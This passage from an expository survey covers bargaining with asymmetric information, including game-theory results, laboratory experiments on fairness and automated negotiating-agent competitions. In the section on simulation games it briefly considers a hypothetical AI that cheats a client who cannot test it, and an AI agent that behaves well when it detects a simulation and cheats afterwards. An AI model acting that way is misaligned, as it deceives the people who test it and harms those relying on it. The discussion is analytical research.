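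Feinberg and Skrzypacz also construct a solution showing how the delay unfolds. The informed seller opens below 1 and raises its price after each refusal. The uninformed seller sometimes charges the same prices and sometimes gives in and asks 0.2, while the high-value buyer sometimes accepts and sometimes waits. With each refusal, the uninformed seller thinks it more likely that the buyer's value is low, and with each high price, the buyer thinks it more likely that the seller knows the buyer's value.

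Their formulas can be applied to a case in which the uninformed seller puts the chance of a high value at 10 percent and the high-value buyer thinks the seller is equally likely to be informed or uninformed. With very frequent offers, the opening price is about 0.71, and the standoff can last until delay has reduced the gain by 29 percent. An informed seller expects about 0.71, although it would have earned 1 from a buyer who knew it was informed. The high-value buyer expects about 0.36, compared with an average of 0.40 if it could tell the two sellers apart. The uninformed seller expects 0.2 in either case, so the buyer's doubt benefits nobody, and it hurts the informed seller most.

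The delay disappears if even the better-informed seller is slightly uncertain. A seller who is 99 percent sure that the buyer's value is high will still cut its price quickly after repeated refusals, so the buyer has good reason to wait, and the price soon falls to 0.2. In this model, a near-perfect estimate of the buyer's value is therefore worth far less to the seller than knowing it exactly. The difference may be smaller in practice, because even a leaked price limit could be out of date or planted.

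The result also depends on restricting what the buyer infers from surprising offers. Feinberg and Skrzypacz assume that the buyer won't attribute an offer to a kind of seller that could never gain from making it, and that once the seller's knowledge is revealed, the parties bargain as if it had been known from the start. Without such restrictions, there are solutions with no delay, in which the buyer treats every unexpectedly high price as a bluff and even the informed seller has to ask a low price.

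Friedenberg (2019) shows in *Bargaining Under Strategic Uncertainty* that negotiators who are certain of each other's payoffs may still delay agreement if they are unsure how the other would respond to a surprise move.

### What partial information can do to the division

A seller often knows something about the most a buyer would pay, but not the exact amount. The seller may learn only that the buyer belongs to some group, such as students or people with expensive phones, and set a price for each group. In *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013) work out every division of the gains that such information could produce when the seller makes a final offer.

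There are three obvious bounds on what the two sides can gain. Buyers can't lose, because they can refuse to buy. The seller can't earn less than it would from its best single price, because it can ignore the groups and charge everyone that price. Together, the two sides can't gain more than the good's value to the buyers minus its cost. Bergemann and colleagues prove that every outcome within these bounds is possible under some way of grouping the buyers. In the example with uniform values, the seller can get anything from 1/4 to 1/2, and the buyer can get between zero and whatever remains of the 1/2 they can share.

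One of their examples has equal numbers of buyers who value a good at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Let there be 75 buyers, 15 at each value in dollars, and no production costs. A seller who can't tell them apart asks $3, sells to 45 of them and earns $135. Those buyers gain $45 in total, and the other 30 go without a good that is worth $45 to them. Now suppose the seller can sort the buyers into these groups:

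| Group | Value $1 | Value $2 | Value $3 | Value $4 | Value $5 | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | $1 |
| B | 0 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 8 | $2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | $3 |

In group A, the seller earns $27 whether it charges $1 and sells to 27 buyers or charges $3 and sells to nine. In group B, it earns the same at $2 as at $3. If it chooses the lower price in both groups, everyone buys, the seller still earns $135, and the buyers' gain doubles to $90. With a slightly different mix of buyers, the seller would earn more at the lower prices.

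Other groupings harm buyers without helping the seller. In a group where nine buyers value the good at $4, three at $3 and two at $2, the seller earns $36 by asking either $3 or $4. If it asks $4, nine buyers pay exactly what the good is worth to them and five go without. If every group is like this, the seller earns no more than it would by charging everyone a single price, and the buyers gain nothing.

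Who benefits therefore depends heavily on which buyers the information groups together, not just on how much the seller learns. Whoever controls the data may be able to influence that grouping. Bergemann and colleagues imagine an internet company that releases data to sellers in a form chosen to help consumers. One difficulty they note is that buyers with the same value must be assigned to different groups at random. In the table, someone who values the good at $5 may pay $1, $2 or $3, so buyers would still have reason to disguise themselves.

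Ordinary ways of grouping buyers may fall far short of the outcome that is best for them. In a case the economist Arthur Pigou analysed in 1920, a seller serves two groups with straight-line demand curves. Charging each group a separate price leaves total sales unchanged but shifts some of the goods to people who value them less, so the total gain falls. The range of possible outcomes also shrinks if buyers can choose how many units to buy, although information can still help or harm both sides. *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'* (Kuwahara, 2026) corrected a secondary claim about whether one group per price is always enough, but the main theorem still holds.

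The seller never loses by knowing more in this model because the buyers can't stay away, bind themselves or make counteroffers. This puts the seller in much the same position as Blackwell's lone decision-maker. With a travel cost of 0.1, the same seller could earn less than it would by charging a single price, as it did when its customer stayed at home.

### Agents that can simulate each other

An agent with a copy of its counterpart's program can run it to see what the counterpart will do. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which one player can simulate the other in return for a fixed deduction from its payoff. They assume that the simulation predicts the other player's exact action, including the outcome of any random choice. The simulated player either doesn't know it is in a simulation or can't react to that fact,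 and the simulator always makes its best reply to what it learns.

The main example concerns trust. Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI is honest, Alice and Bobble split a profit of $50,000. If it cheats, Bobble takes all $150,000. Alice expects to be cheated, so she declines. Bobble then shares part of the AI's code, which lets Alice hire a programmer for $7,000 to test what the AI will do.

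Bobble would never cheat if Alice always ran the test, making the test a waste of money, but would always cheat if she never ran it. In the equilibrium with cooperation, Alice tests with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts Bobble without testing, while Bobble cheats with probability 7 percent. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000, so the company also benefits from Alice's ability to test it. A cheaper test would not change how often Alice runs it, because testing five times in six leaves Bobble indifferent between honesty and cheating. But if the test cost $1,000, Bobble would cheat only 1 percent of the time. Alice walking away also remains an equilibrium, so the test makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

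Kovařík and colleagues prove that when distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle, simulation that takes little enough effort always allows an outcome that is better for both players. In other situations simulation can do harm. In one of their examples, two people could found a startup that would bring each a payoff of 100. One would keep the profit in an account protected by a four-letter password. The other could try to steal it, but a wrong guess would mean jail. If the potential thief can simulate with little effort how the partner picks a password, theft becomes safe. The partner foresees this and refuses to join, so both miss out on the payoff of 100.

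This is the visiting problem again, and a high cost of access solves it. Once the buyer has arrived, learning the buyer's value is worth 1/4 to the seller. If learning it costs less than that, the seller will do it, so the buyer stays home. The seller is therefore better off when it costs more than 1/4, because the buyer can then safely come.

Simulation can also hurt only the player who uses it, as in Schelling's argument. Kovařík and colleagues give a game in which, without simulation, the simulator would get 2 and the other player 1. When simulation is available, the other player can choose a different action, knowing the simulator will see it and adapt, and the simulator then gets 1 and the other player 2. This can happen even when simulation is free and voluntary. An agent that reads its counterpart's program before every offer gives the counterpart a reason to write a program that refuses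 to concede.

Several of the model's assumptions are hard to meet. The counterpart may supply fake code or change the code after sharing it. A capable AI agent may also be able to tell a simulation from a real negotiation, in which case it could behave well in the simulation and cheat afterwards. The model also covers only the case where one side has access to the other's code.

### Revealing private information on conditions

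With two-way access, the sides could make an exchange in which each opens its records only if the other will not abuse them. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, model this with commitment devices. A device is a binding rule that determines what a party does and whether it reveals its private information, depending on the others' devices. The model has no mediator, but the parties can coordinate through a shared random signal, and anything they reveal must be true.

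Their example is a dispute between two countries over territory. The first offers a split, and the second can accept or fight. The first doesn't know whether the second's army is strong. If it thinks strength is unlikely, it offers too little, and a strong second country goes to war, although both would have been better off with a peaceful split. Inspectors would confirm the army's strength, but they would also discover which of two sites is the country's weak point. The first country wouldn't risk a sneak attack on a guess, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong site than it would gain by attacking the right one. It would attack if it knew the site, so the strong country keeps the inspectors out.

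Economists have found that parties who can prove facts often end up revealing everything. A strong country would show its strength, and others would take silence for weakness. That reasoning fails here because the evidence that proves a country's strength also reveals a weak point. Conditional devices let the second country admit inspectors only if the first has already committed to offering a fair split and not exploiting the weak point.

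DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any achievable outcome that gives each party at least what it could expect if the others set out to punish it. These outcomes can be efficient even in settings where Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that bargaining must miss some worthwhile deals. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem depends on parties being free to misreport their limits, but with these devices, a party that won't reveal its true limit under the agreed terms gets no deal.

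If a seller's cost and a buyer's value are both uniform between 0 and 1, the devices could reveal both and trade at the midpoint whenever the value exceeds the cost. The expected total gain would be 1/6, compared with 9/64 under the best procedure without the devices. A seller with a cost of 0.3 and a buyer with a value of 0.5 would trade at 0.4, whereas they miss the sale in the sealed-offer procedure.

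The simplest devices cooperate only with an exact match, so they are brittle. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also design a program whose cooperation depends on how other programs behave. With a small probability ε, it reveals its information and carries out the agreed deal unconditionally. Otherwise it simulates the other programs and does the same only if they cooperate. The unconditional cases eventually end the chain of simulations, which would otherwise continue forever when two such programs meet. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that the two-player version closely resembles an earlier program by Caspar Oesterheld. The design leaves the program slightly exploitable. If ε is 1 percent, a cheat can gain at most about 2 percent of the highest payoff in the game.

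DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of 2023 had the transparency and ability to commit that this requires. Sharing a program may reveal private data stored in it, so they suggest keeping the strategy code separate from that data. They also suggest letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a sealed environment, which deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything that the other side hasn't agreed to release.

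Even with perfect devices, the parties would still have to settle how to divide the gains. Under the theorem, the rice could sell for $1.20 or $1.80, and a stable pair of programs could target either price. If the buyer's program accepts only the lower price and the seller's only the higher, each will treat the other as uncooperative, and the sale will fall through even though both programs could have verified that it would yield a joint gain of a dollar.

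## Experiments with people

Theories of bargaining are hard to test with cash because their predictions depend on how much risk each person will accept, which an experimenter can't see. In 1979 Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf avoided this problem by having students bargain over lottery tickets. Two players have a fixed time to divide 100 tickets. A player who gets 40 tickets has a 40 percent chance of winning a cash prize set individually for that player, and otherwise wins nothing. If time runs out before they agree, neither wins anything. Since each player either wins the prize or gets nothing, attitudes to risk don't matter, and the number of tickets measures how good a deal is for each side.

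The two players are in identical positions when their payoffs are measured in tickets, even if one prize is much larger. The Nash bargaining solution therefore gives each player 50 tickets, whether or not they know each other's prizes. Both already know everything the theory uses, which is that each player wants more tickets and would rather have any number than none.

In *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Malouf (1982) report on a game in which pairs of students divided lottery tickets for prizes of $1.25 and $3.75. In eight pairs who knew only their own prizes, the player with the smaller prize finished 2.5 tickets behind on average, close to an even split. In 11 pairs who knew both prizes, that player finished 34.6 tickets ahead on average, or about 67 to 33. A split of 75 to 25 would have given both players the same expected winnings, about 94 cents. When both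 prizes were $1, the average split was even in both groups.

Those are small groups, but the result held up when Roth and Malouf replaced the tickets with chips worth 1 cent to one player and 3 cents to the other. In the games closest to the original, the player with the 1-cent chips got about 36 more chips than the other player when both knew the values, and less than one more when each knew only the value of their own.

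The setting affected how closely people kept to equal winnings. In a 1975 experiment that Roth and Malouf review, pairs of undergraduates sat at a table and divided 60 chips, each worth 1 cent to one student and 2 cents to the other. All ten pairs split the chips 40 and 20, so each student earned 40 cents. The students in the later studies bargained anonymously through computer terminals, and their agreements varied much more.

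### Whose knowledge changes the deal

In earlier experiments, either both players knew both prizes or neither did. *The Role of Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Murnighan, 1982) tested the effect of each player's knowledge separately. One player could win $20 and the other $5, and each always knew their own prize. Depending on the condition, neither player, only the $20 player, only the $5 player, or both players also knew the other's prize.

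Roth and Murnighan ran each of these four conditions in two ways. In one, both players read the same instructions, which explained who would learn what, so this was common knowledge. In the other, the instructions told players only that their counterpart might or might not know their prize. The table shows how often each of the eight groups failed to agree, taken from the lecture slides *Nash Bargaining*, and the pattern of agreements that Roth (1986) describes in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*. The $5 player's share of the tickets is listed first.

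| Who knew both prizes | Where agreements clustered | No deal, common knowledge | No deal, not common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 50–50 | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 50–50 | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 50–50 and 80–20 | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 50–50 and 80–20 | 17% | 26% |

An 80–20 split in the $5 player's favour gives both players expected winnings of $4. Agreements shifted towards this split only when the $5 player knew both prizes. In those conditions, according to Crawford, the average agreement moved more than halfway from an even split to 80–20, which puts the $5 player's average share above 65 percent. The $20 player's knowledge made little difference to the split. $20 players who knew both prizes usually kept their own prize secret. Many $5 players wrote that they suspected unfair treatment, but most of them still settled for 50–50.

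Bargaining failed most often, 33 percent of the time, when only the $5 player knew both prizes and this was not common knowledge. Roth's explanation is that the $5 player asks for more tickets because their prize is smaller, and the $20 player, who can't check this, is sceptical. The scepticism is honest, but the $5 player can't tell whether it is real or a bargaining ploy.

When it was not common knowledge who knew what, $5 players gained nothing overall from knowing both prizes, because more frequent failures to agree cancelled out the better terms. In a rough calculation, a player who gets 50 tickets per agreement and fails to agree 8 percent of the time averages 46 tickets per negotiation, while one who gets 65 and fails 33 percent of the time averages about 44. The $5 player's knowledge still halves the $20 player's average, from 46 tickets to about 23.

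The same calculation gives a different answer when it was common knowledge which players knew both prizes. A $5 player who was the only one to know both would average about 53 tickets, compared with 43 when neither player did. Knowing both prizes seems to have helped the $5 player more when the counterpart was aware of it than when the counterpart was unsure. In the earlier example, by contrast, the seller did best by looking at the buyer's value in secret. That seller used the information to set a price, which works better when the buyer is unsuspecting, whereas the $5 player had to use it to persuade the counterpart.

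### Why fairness explains this better than extraction

A seller who learns a buyer's price limit learns both how far it can push the buyer and how much the buyer stands to gain from the deal. In the lottery game, a player who learns that the other could win $20 learns what the other stands to gain, but not the fewest tickets the other would accept, since any number is better than none. The information does support the argument that, in fairness, someone playing for $5 should get more tickets than someone playing for $20.

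The $20 players who found out that their counterpart had only $5 at stake held out for 50–50 and generally got it. This counts against the idea that the $5 player also benefits from learning that the counterpart has more to lose if the talks fail. If that were so, the $20 players should have become more willing to give way when they learned that their counterpart had less to lose.

*Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) summarises stronger evidence from a 1981 experiment by Roth, Malouf and Murnighan. The experimenters stated the prizes in chips that the players could exchange for money. In one condition, each player knew how many chips the other could win but not what those chips were worth. A player with the smaller number of chips could make every argument that a player with the smaller cash prize could make, by replacing "dollars" with "chips". The players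 still split the tickets about evenly, as they did when they knew nothing about each other's prizes. If the earlier effect had come from the extra moves that information makes possible, it should have appeared in this condition too. When the players knew the cash value of both prizes, the split shifted as before. They apparently accepted unequal money, but not unequal chips, as a reason to split the tickets unequally.

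If the players had been trying to be fair, those with the $20 prize would not have hidden it. Crawford interprets the results as bargainers using ideas of fairness to coordinate. Each player needs to predict where the other will stop conceding, and an equal division of something both can see is an obvious place. Money is the most persuasive thing to divide equally, followed by tickets and then chips. If a $20 player conceals the prize, an equal division of tickets is the only standard both players can apply.

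If that is right, changing what people expect should change the deal even when their information stays the same. Roth and Schoumaker tested this with prizes of $40 and $10, which both players knew. Each student played 25 games. Two groups played the first 15 against a computer, though the instructions described the opponent as a person. The computer was programmed to push for splits of about 80–20 in favour of the $10 player in one group and 50–50 in the other. A third group played only against other students. In the last ten games, all the students played others from their own group, and each could see the results of the opponent's games 11 to 15. Roth and Schoumaker found that different expectations could persist and lead to different payoffs, so knowing the prizes did not by itself determine which standard the players would use.

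Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, point out that people may also choose equal splits because they dislike inequality, want to punish unkindness, feel guilty about letting others down or are following a social norm. An experiment in which the obvious split is also the equal one can't easily separate these motives from coordination. But none of these explanations involves using the information to find the worst deal the counterpart would accept.

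### When one side makes the final offer

In the ultimatum game, a proposer makes a responder a take-it-or-leave-it offer to divide a sum of money. A purely self-interested responder accepts any gain, so it shouldn't matter whether the responder knows the total.

Croson (1996), in *Information in Ultimatum Games*, tested this with Harvard students who divided $10 once, with no chance to learn or build a reputation. The average offer was $4.50 when responders knew that the total was $10, and $3.57 when only the proposer knew. Responders who didn't know the total also refused slightly less often (4 percent compared with 7 percent), so proposers earned about a dollar more on average when only they knew it.

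How the offer was expressed also mattered. Some proposers offered a percentage of the money instead of a dollar amount. When the responder knew the total, the two forms contained the same information, but responders refused 21 percent of the percentage offers. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said they would have insisted on about 32 percent of the money, while those who had received dollar offers said $2.11. The percentage probably made them compare their share with the other player's. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Social comparisons in ultimatum bargaining*, found that telling responders the total raised both offers and refusals, and that telling them the average offer made to other people had effects of similar size.

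Croson also describes an experiment by John Kagel, Chung Kim and Donald Moser in which the proposer divided 100 chips that were worth different amounts to the two players. Either both players knew both values, or only the proposer did, or only the responder did. The divisions tended to be more equal when both knew.

*Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed* (Huang, Kessler and Niederle, 2023) covers every combination of knowledge, which none of the studies above does. Its experiment is close to the price bargaining of earlier sections. The good was worth 70 or 90 to the buyer and cost the seller 10 or 30, with equal chances, and each unit of value was worth 50 cents. The buyer made one final offer. 374 people at Wharton and Stanford played 30 rounds with changing partners, and everyone knew which side was informed. The table shows how they divided the available surplus in the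 last ten rounds.

| Who knew the other's limit | Buyer's share | Seller's share | Lost through refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 49.2% | 39.0% | 11.8% |
| Only the seller | 53.8% | 35.1% | 11.1% |
| Only the buyer | 54.9% | 34.5% | 10.6% |
| Neither | 54.2% | 31.9% | 13.9% |

If both sides cared only about money, knowing the other's cost or value would help the buyer but not the seller. A buyer who didn't know the seller's cost would offer about 30, which any seller would accept. A buyer who knew it could save 20 units with half the sellers by offering them just over 10, an average gain of 10 units, or $5. In the experiment, buyers gained less than one percentage point from knowing the cost when the seller didn't know the buyer's value, and lost almost five when the seller did. Sellers could only accept or refuse, yet they gained three to five points from knowing the buyer's value.

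The offers show why sellers benefited. When the seller didn't know the buyer's value, buyers with a value of 90 made offers much like those of buyers with a value of 70. If the buyer knew the seller's cost, hiding a value of 90 lowered the average offer by 6.8 units. Sellers made hiding a high value easier by overestimating how often a low offer came from a buyer with a low value.

Knowing the seller's cost may have hurt buyers because they lost an excuse for making low offers. An offer of 35 gives a seller with a cost of 30 a gain of only 5, but a buyer who doesn't know the cost may have believed that the seller would gain 25. Among sellers who didn't know the buyer's value, those with the higher cost were 14 percentage points more likely to accept a given offer when the buyer didn't know their cost either. Ignorance helped these buyers by making a stingy offer look less deliberate, whereas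 in Schelling's examples it helps by preventing a negotiator from conceding.

Experiments with stakes this small can show that information changes behaviour, and in which direction, because the researchers vary only what people know. The size of the effect is less likely to hold in business. A student who refuses $2 to punish a greedy proposer gives up very little, while a firm that refuses a sizeable profit for the same reason may have to explain itself to its owners. Someone negotiating for an employer may also care less about how the two sides' profits compare. Practice matters too, since refusals became rarer over the 30 rounds that Huang, Kessler and Niederle studied. But a supplier who must deal with the same customer next year may have more reason to refuse a bad offer than an anonymous student, who has no reputation to protect.

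### Free talk about a hidden total

When the parties can make as many offers as they like but only one knows the size of the surplus, the informed side can claim that there is little to share, and the other side has to find a way to make that claim costly. *Using Machine Learning to understand Bargaining Experiments* (Camerer, Chen and colleagues, 2019) studies a game in which two people have ten seconds to divide a sum that only one of them knows. The sum is equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from $1 to $6.

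In one solution they derive, the players always agree when the sum is $4 or more, and the uninformed player gets $2. When the sum is $3, the players split it equally but agree only 80 percent of the time. An informed player with $4 therefore gains nothing by pretending to have $3, because keeping $2.50 80 percent of the time averages $2, the same as being honest. The players agree 60 percent of the time when the sum is $2 and 40 percent when it is $1. The failures are wasteful, but without them the uninformed player would have no reason to believe that the sum was small.

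An earlier experiment by Robert Forsythe, John Kennan and Barry Sopher used two possible sums and let people exchange free-form messages. Camerer and colleagues report that its results broadly matched this kind of theory. They also found that a statistical model could predict which negotiations would fail about as accurately from the bargaining behaviour alone as from the hidden sum.

If the uninformed player could see the sum, these failures would no longer serve a purpose, but they might not disappear. In Roth and Murnighan's experiment, 17 percent of negotiations failed even when both players knew both prizes and knew that the other did too.

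### Deals with several terms

In all of these games, one player's gain in tickets, chips or money is the other's loss. Information could do more good in a negotiation over several terms, where trading one term for another can raise the two sides' combined gain. *Knowledge of Opponents' Power in Power-Asymmetric Negotiations* (Wong, 2015) cites a 1990 finding by Leigh Thompson and Reid Hastie that people often miss such trades because they assume the other side has the same priorities.

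Wong found similar errors in negotiators' guesses about each other's limits. In his experiment, 224 students in London negotiated a job contract in pairs, face to face, for up to 30 minutes. The employer would get 6,000 points by walking away and the employee only 1,200. Before learning anything about the other side, employers guessed on average that the employee's fallback was worth 5,690 points, and employees guessed that the employer's was worth 1,375. Each side assumed that the other's fallback was much like its own. An uninformed negotiator may therefore be confident in a badly mistaken model of the opponent.

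The contract had six terms. The two sides wanted the same starting date, and they could gain by trading a larger bonus for less annual leave, or medical coverage for a company car. Meeting halfway on every term gave them 12,800 points together, while the best contract gave them 18,800. Each student earned 10 pence per 100 points. Wong told some students the other side's fallback, but told none of them how much the other side valued each term. No student knew whether their counterpart had been told their fallback.

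| Who knew the other's fallback | Average joint points | Employer's share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16,929 | 47.5% |
| Only the employer | 16,086 | 53.9% |
| Only the employee | 17,964 | 51.6% |
| Both | 15,789 | 54.8% |

Even with no help, pairs captured about two thirds of the 6,000 extra points available beyond the halfway deal. Employers had a much better fallback but took slightly less than half, presumably because they didn't realise they had an advantage. Once they knew, they took a larger share, but the total was smaller.

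The larger share fits the theory that knowing a counterpart's limit mainly helps a negotiator capture value, but the smaller total does not. In the earlier price-and-delivery example, the informed buyer drove a harder bargain and still kept the deal efficient, a combination people seem to find difficult. Wong suggests that employers who knew how much the employee needed the job began to compete for points and stopped looking for trades, though the experiment didn't measure this directly.

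Informed employees had the opposite effect. When only they knew the other side's fallback, they took a smaller share, but the total rose by about 1,000 points. They may have realised that the employer could easily walk away and worked harder to find a contract it would prefer to its fallback. The gain disappeared when the employer was informed too. The employer always had the stronger position, so the experiment can't show whether the same would happen if the employee had it.

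Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2023), in *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, also found that people could often reach efficient deals over several issues without knowing all the details, provided they could negotiate the issues as a bundle. More information made agreement more likely when the surplus was small, but it could backfire by encouraging people to take more risks and creating more conflict. When there is little to gain, the main danger is probably that the parties miss a worthwhile deal, and information helps them see it. A larger surplus is easier to notice, but it gives an informed party more to hold out for.

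## Tournaments between programmed negotiators

The informed employers in Wong's experiment took a larger share of a smaller total, perhaps because knowing their advantage made them competitive. A program reacts that way only if its designer programs it to. Researchers can also change what a program knows about its counterpart without changing anything else about it, which they can't do with a person. Since 2010, the annual Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has supplied many programs for such tests.

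### How a program chooses an offer

In most of these contests, two programs take turns making offers on several terms until one accepts or time runs out. Each program scores every possible deal between 0 and 1, usually with a weighted sum, and has a target score that falls as the deadline approaches. Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluating practical negotiating agents*, give a common formula for the target. If *t* is the fraction of the time that has passed, and the target falls from *P*max to *P*min, then

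target = *P*min + (*P*max − *P*min)(1 − *t*^(1/*e*))

The number *e* sets how fast a program concedes. If the target falls from 1 to 0 over the negotiation, a program with an *e* of 1 has a target of 0.5 halfway through. With an *e* of 0.2, the target is still 0.97 at that point, and 0.41 when a tenth of the time is left.

Many deals can meet the same target. In the earlier price-and-delivery example, the buyer gives price a weight of 0.3 and delivery a weight of 0.7. It scores 0.7 if it gets its ideal delivery terms and concedes completely on price, or if it gets its ideal price and 57 percent of what it wants on delivery. The deal with ideal delivery is worth 0.8 to the seller, while the deal with the ideal price is worth only 0.09. A buyer program with no opponent model may choose between them at random, but one with a good model offers the deal that the seller prefers and still scores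 0.7.

This choice can help both sides. Suppose both lower their targets steadily from 1 to 0, and the seller accepts the first offer that meets its target. If the buyer always demands the same score on price as on delivery, they reach a deal when both targets have fallen to 0.5. If the buyer knows the seller's weights and picks the offer that is best for the seller among those that meet the buyer's own target, they reach a deal at about 0.73.

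### Learning preferences from offers

The simplest way to estimate a counterpart's weights from its offers is a frequency model, which counts how often each option appears. If a car buyer asks for blue in 95 of 100 offers but keeps changing the length of the warranty, the model infers that colour matters a lot to the buyer and that blue is the favourite. This inference is unreliable if the buyer has another reason for repeating the same request.

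A Bayesian model starts with many possible descriptions of the counterpart's preferences and assumes a pattern of concession, such as giving up the same amount each round. After each offer, it raises the probability of the descriptions that fit the pattern and lowers the probability of the rest. This uses more of the information in each offer, but it takes more computing time, and a counterpart that concedes in some other way will mislead the model.

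### What perfect knowledge was worth

*Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2012) is the closest early test of access to a value model. It tested four versions of the falling-target program, each conceding at a different speed. Each version ran with no opponent model, with each of six learned models, and with a perfect model of the counterpart's utility function. When it had a model, the program took a set of deals about equally good for itself and picked the one the model ranked best for the counterpart.

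The programs faced eight opponents, three of them cooperative and five competitive, in seven scenarios that ranged from a laptop sale with 27 possible deals to a travel plan with 188,160. Some negotiations had a three-minute time limit, while others limited the number of rounds but not the time spent on each. The 17,920 matches took nearly two months on one computer. The table gives the average scores of the programs that used the models. Of the learned models, it includes only the most informative.

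| Opponent model | Score with a three-minute limit | Score with a limit on rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.7285 | 0.7235 |
| Frequency model from the agent HardHeaded | 0.7260 | 0.7196 |
| Frequency model from the agent Smith | 0.7156 | 0.7199 |
| None | 0.7125 | 0.7050 |
| Scalable Bayesian model | 0.7077 | 0.7124 |

Perfect knowledge of the counterpart's preferences raised the average score by 0.016, or about 2 percent, under the three-minute limit. The best frequency model achieved 84 percent of that gain without being told them. One reason is that these programs exchanged about 7,200 offers per negotiation, which gives a frequency model many offers to count. Baarslag and colleagues note in their survey that people may exchange as few as ten. Knowing the counterpart's preferences would probably help more in a negotiation that short, because there would be much less to learn from.

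The gain from perfect knowledge also varied widely between scenarios. It was 0.041 in the travel scenario but about 0.001 in the smallest scenarios, where a program can find the good deals without help. The gain was small where the typical deal was already close to Pareto-efficient and larger where it was far from efficient, because a random choice then wastes more.

The gain depended even more on the opponent. Perfect knowledge added 0.068 against Gahboninho and 0.040 against IAMcrazyHaggler, which makes random offers. It added less than 0.01 against each of the other six, so two of the eight opponents account for 84 percent of the total gain. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues expected the largest gains against competitive opponents, because these accept few deals and a program that doesn't know their preferences easily misses those deals. HardHeaded is also competitive, but perfect knowledge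 added only 0.0015 against it. They attribute this to HardHeaded's own good opponent model, which already made its offers close to efficient. If they are right, it is often enough for one side to know what the other wants.

These gains were measured only for the side with the model. The experiment did not report the counterpart's score, but the counterpart probably gained as well. With perfect knowledge, agents reached deals slightly earlier, when both sides' targets tend to be higher. The average distance from the nearest efficient deal fell from 0.0059 to 0.0007, and outcomes moved closer to the Nash bargaining solution, which would be surprising if the informed side had been gaining at the other's expense.

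But the programs' targets fell on a fixed schedule whatever their model of the counterpart contained, so they could use the model only to make more attractive offers, not to demand more. The informed buyer in the earlier example, who pushed the seller down to its limit, needed to know that limit and to change its demands accordingly. The experiment therefore measures how much knowing a counterpart's weights helps create value, but provides little evidence about how much it helps capture value.

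### Winning without a preference model

The size of these gains helps explain why some of the best early competitors did without a model of the counterpart's preferences. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues write that none of the top three agents in 2010 or 2011 modelled the opponent. According to the organisers, however, the 2011 winner, HardHeaded, used a frequency model of the counterpart's preferences to choose its offers. Gahboninho and IAMhaggler2011, which came second and third, predicted how far the counterpart would concede but did not try to find out what it wanted. They chose their offers at random from the deals that met their targets. Agent K, the 2010 winner, similarly estimated the best offer the counterpart would ever make, set its target accordingly and made random offers above that target.

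Random offers take less time to produce, so a program working under a three-minute limit can make more of them and try more of the possible deals. The Smith frequency model was the best of the learned models when time didn't matter. Under the three-minute limit, programs that used it made only about 4,700 offers, compared with 7,400 for programs with no model, and most of its advantage disappeared. A poor model can also be worse than none, as the Bayesian model in the last row of the table was under the time limit.

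A program's firmness also affected its score more than its choice among equally good deals. In the 2011 final, HardHeaded averaged 0.749 and Gahboninho 0.740, while IAMhaggler2011 averaged 0.686. The two leaders did especially well in the scenarios where the sides' interests conflicted most. Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues measured concession on a scale from 0, for a program that never asks for less than its ideal deal, to 1, for one that offers the counterpart's ideal deal. HardHeaded averaged 0.04 against an opponent that conceded steadily. Gahboninho first tested whether its counterpart would give way, and if so, it conceded almost nothing from then on.

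An agent that models its opponent can still do badly by holding out for too much. ValueModelAgent learned its counterpart's preferences by a more elaborate method than HardHeaded's, but came last of the eight finalists. It refused every deal worth less than 0.7 to it, not counting any deduction for delay. The scenario Nice or Die had only three possible deals: a fair one worth 0.3 to each side, and two that gave one side 1 and the other 0.16. ValueModelAgent averaged 0.137 there, less than it would have got by giving in every time.

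Rankings like these also depend on which other agents take part. Gahboninho had clearly beaten HardHeaded in the 2011 qualifying round, where the field included weaker agents. ChargingBoul, a more recent agent with its own method of opponent modelling, came second in the 2022 league, only 0.001 behind the winner. *ChargingBoul* (2025) reports that the agent came tenth in a later test, which the designers of a rival agent ran with other opponents. A tournament score alone therefore can't show how much an opponent model is worth. The 2012 experiment could show this because it changed the model while keeping the rest of the program and its opponents the same.

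### The league with open preferences

The rules in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2024* (2023) gave agents most of the information that earlier entrants had tried to learn. Each agent could see its own utility function and its counterpart's, but not the counterpart's reservation value. If the talks failed, each side received its own reservation value. Agents could not carry anything they learned from one negotiation to the next.

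Some scenarios were a simple division of a pie, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. Seeing the counterpart's utility function is not much use there, since the counterpart obviously wants more pie. In other scenarios, an extra slice could be worth more to one side than to the other, or some possible deals were inefficient. Even then, any agent could work out before the talks which deals were efficient, so it only had to guess how little the counterpart would accept.

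In *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2024 Challenges and Results*, Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2025) report that 21 teams entered. The teams estimated the hidden limits with methods that included curve fitting, Bayesian learning and neural networks. Most of their agents conceded nothing until the last moment. The rules encouraged this, because a deal in the final round was worth as much as the same deal in the first.

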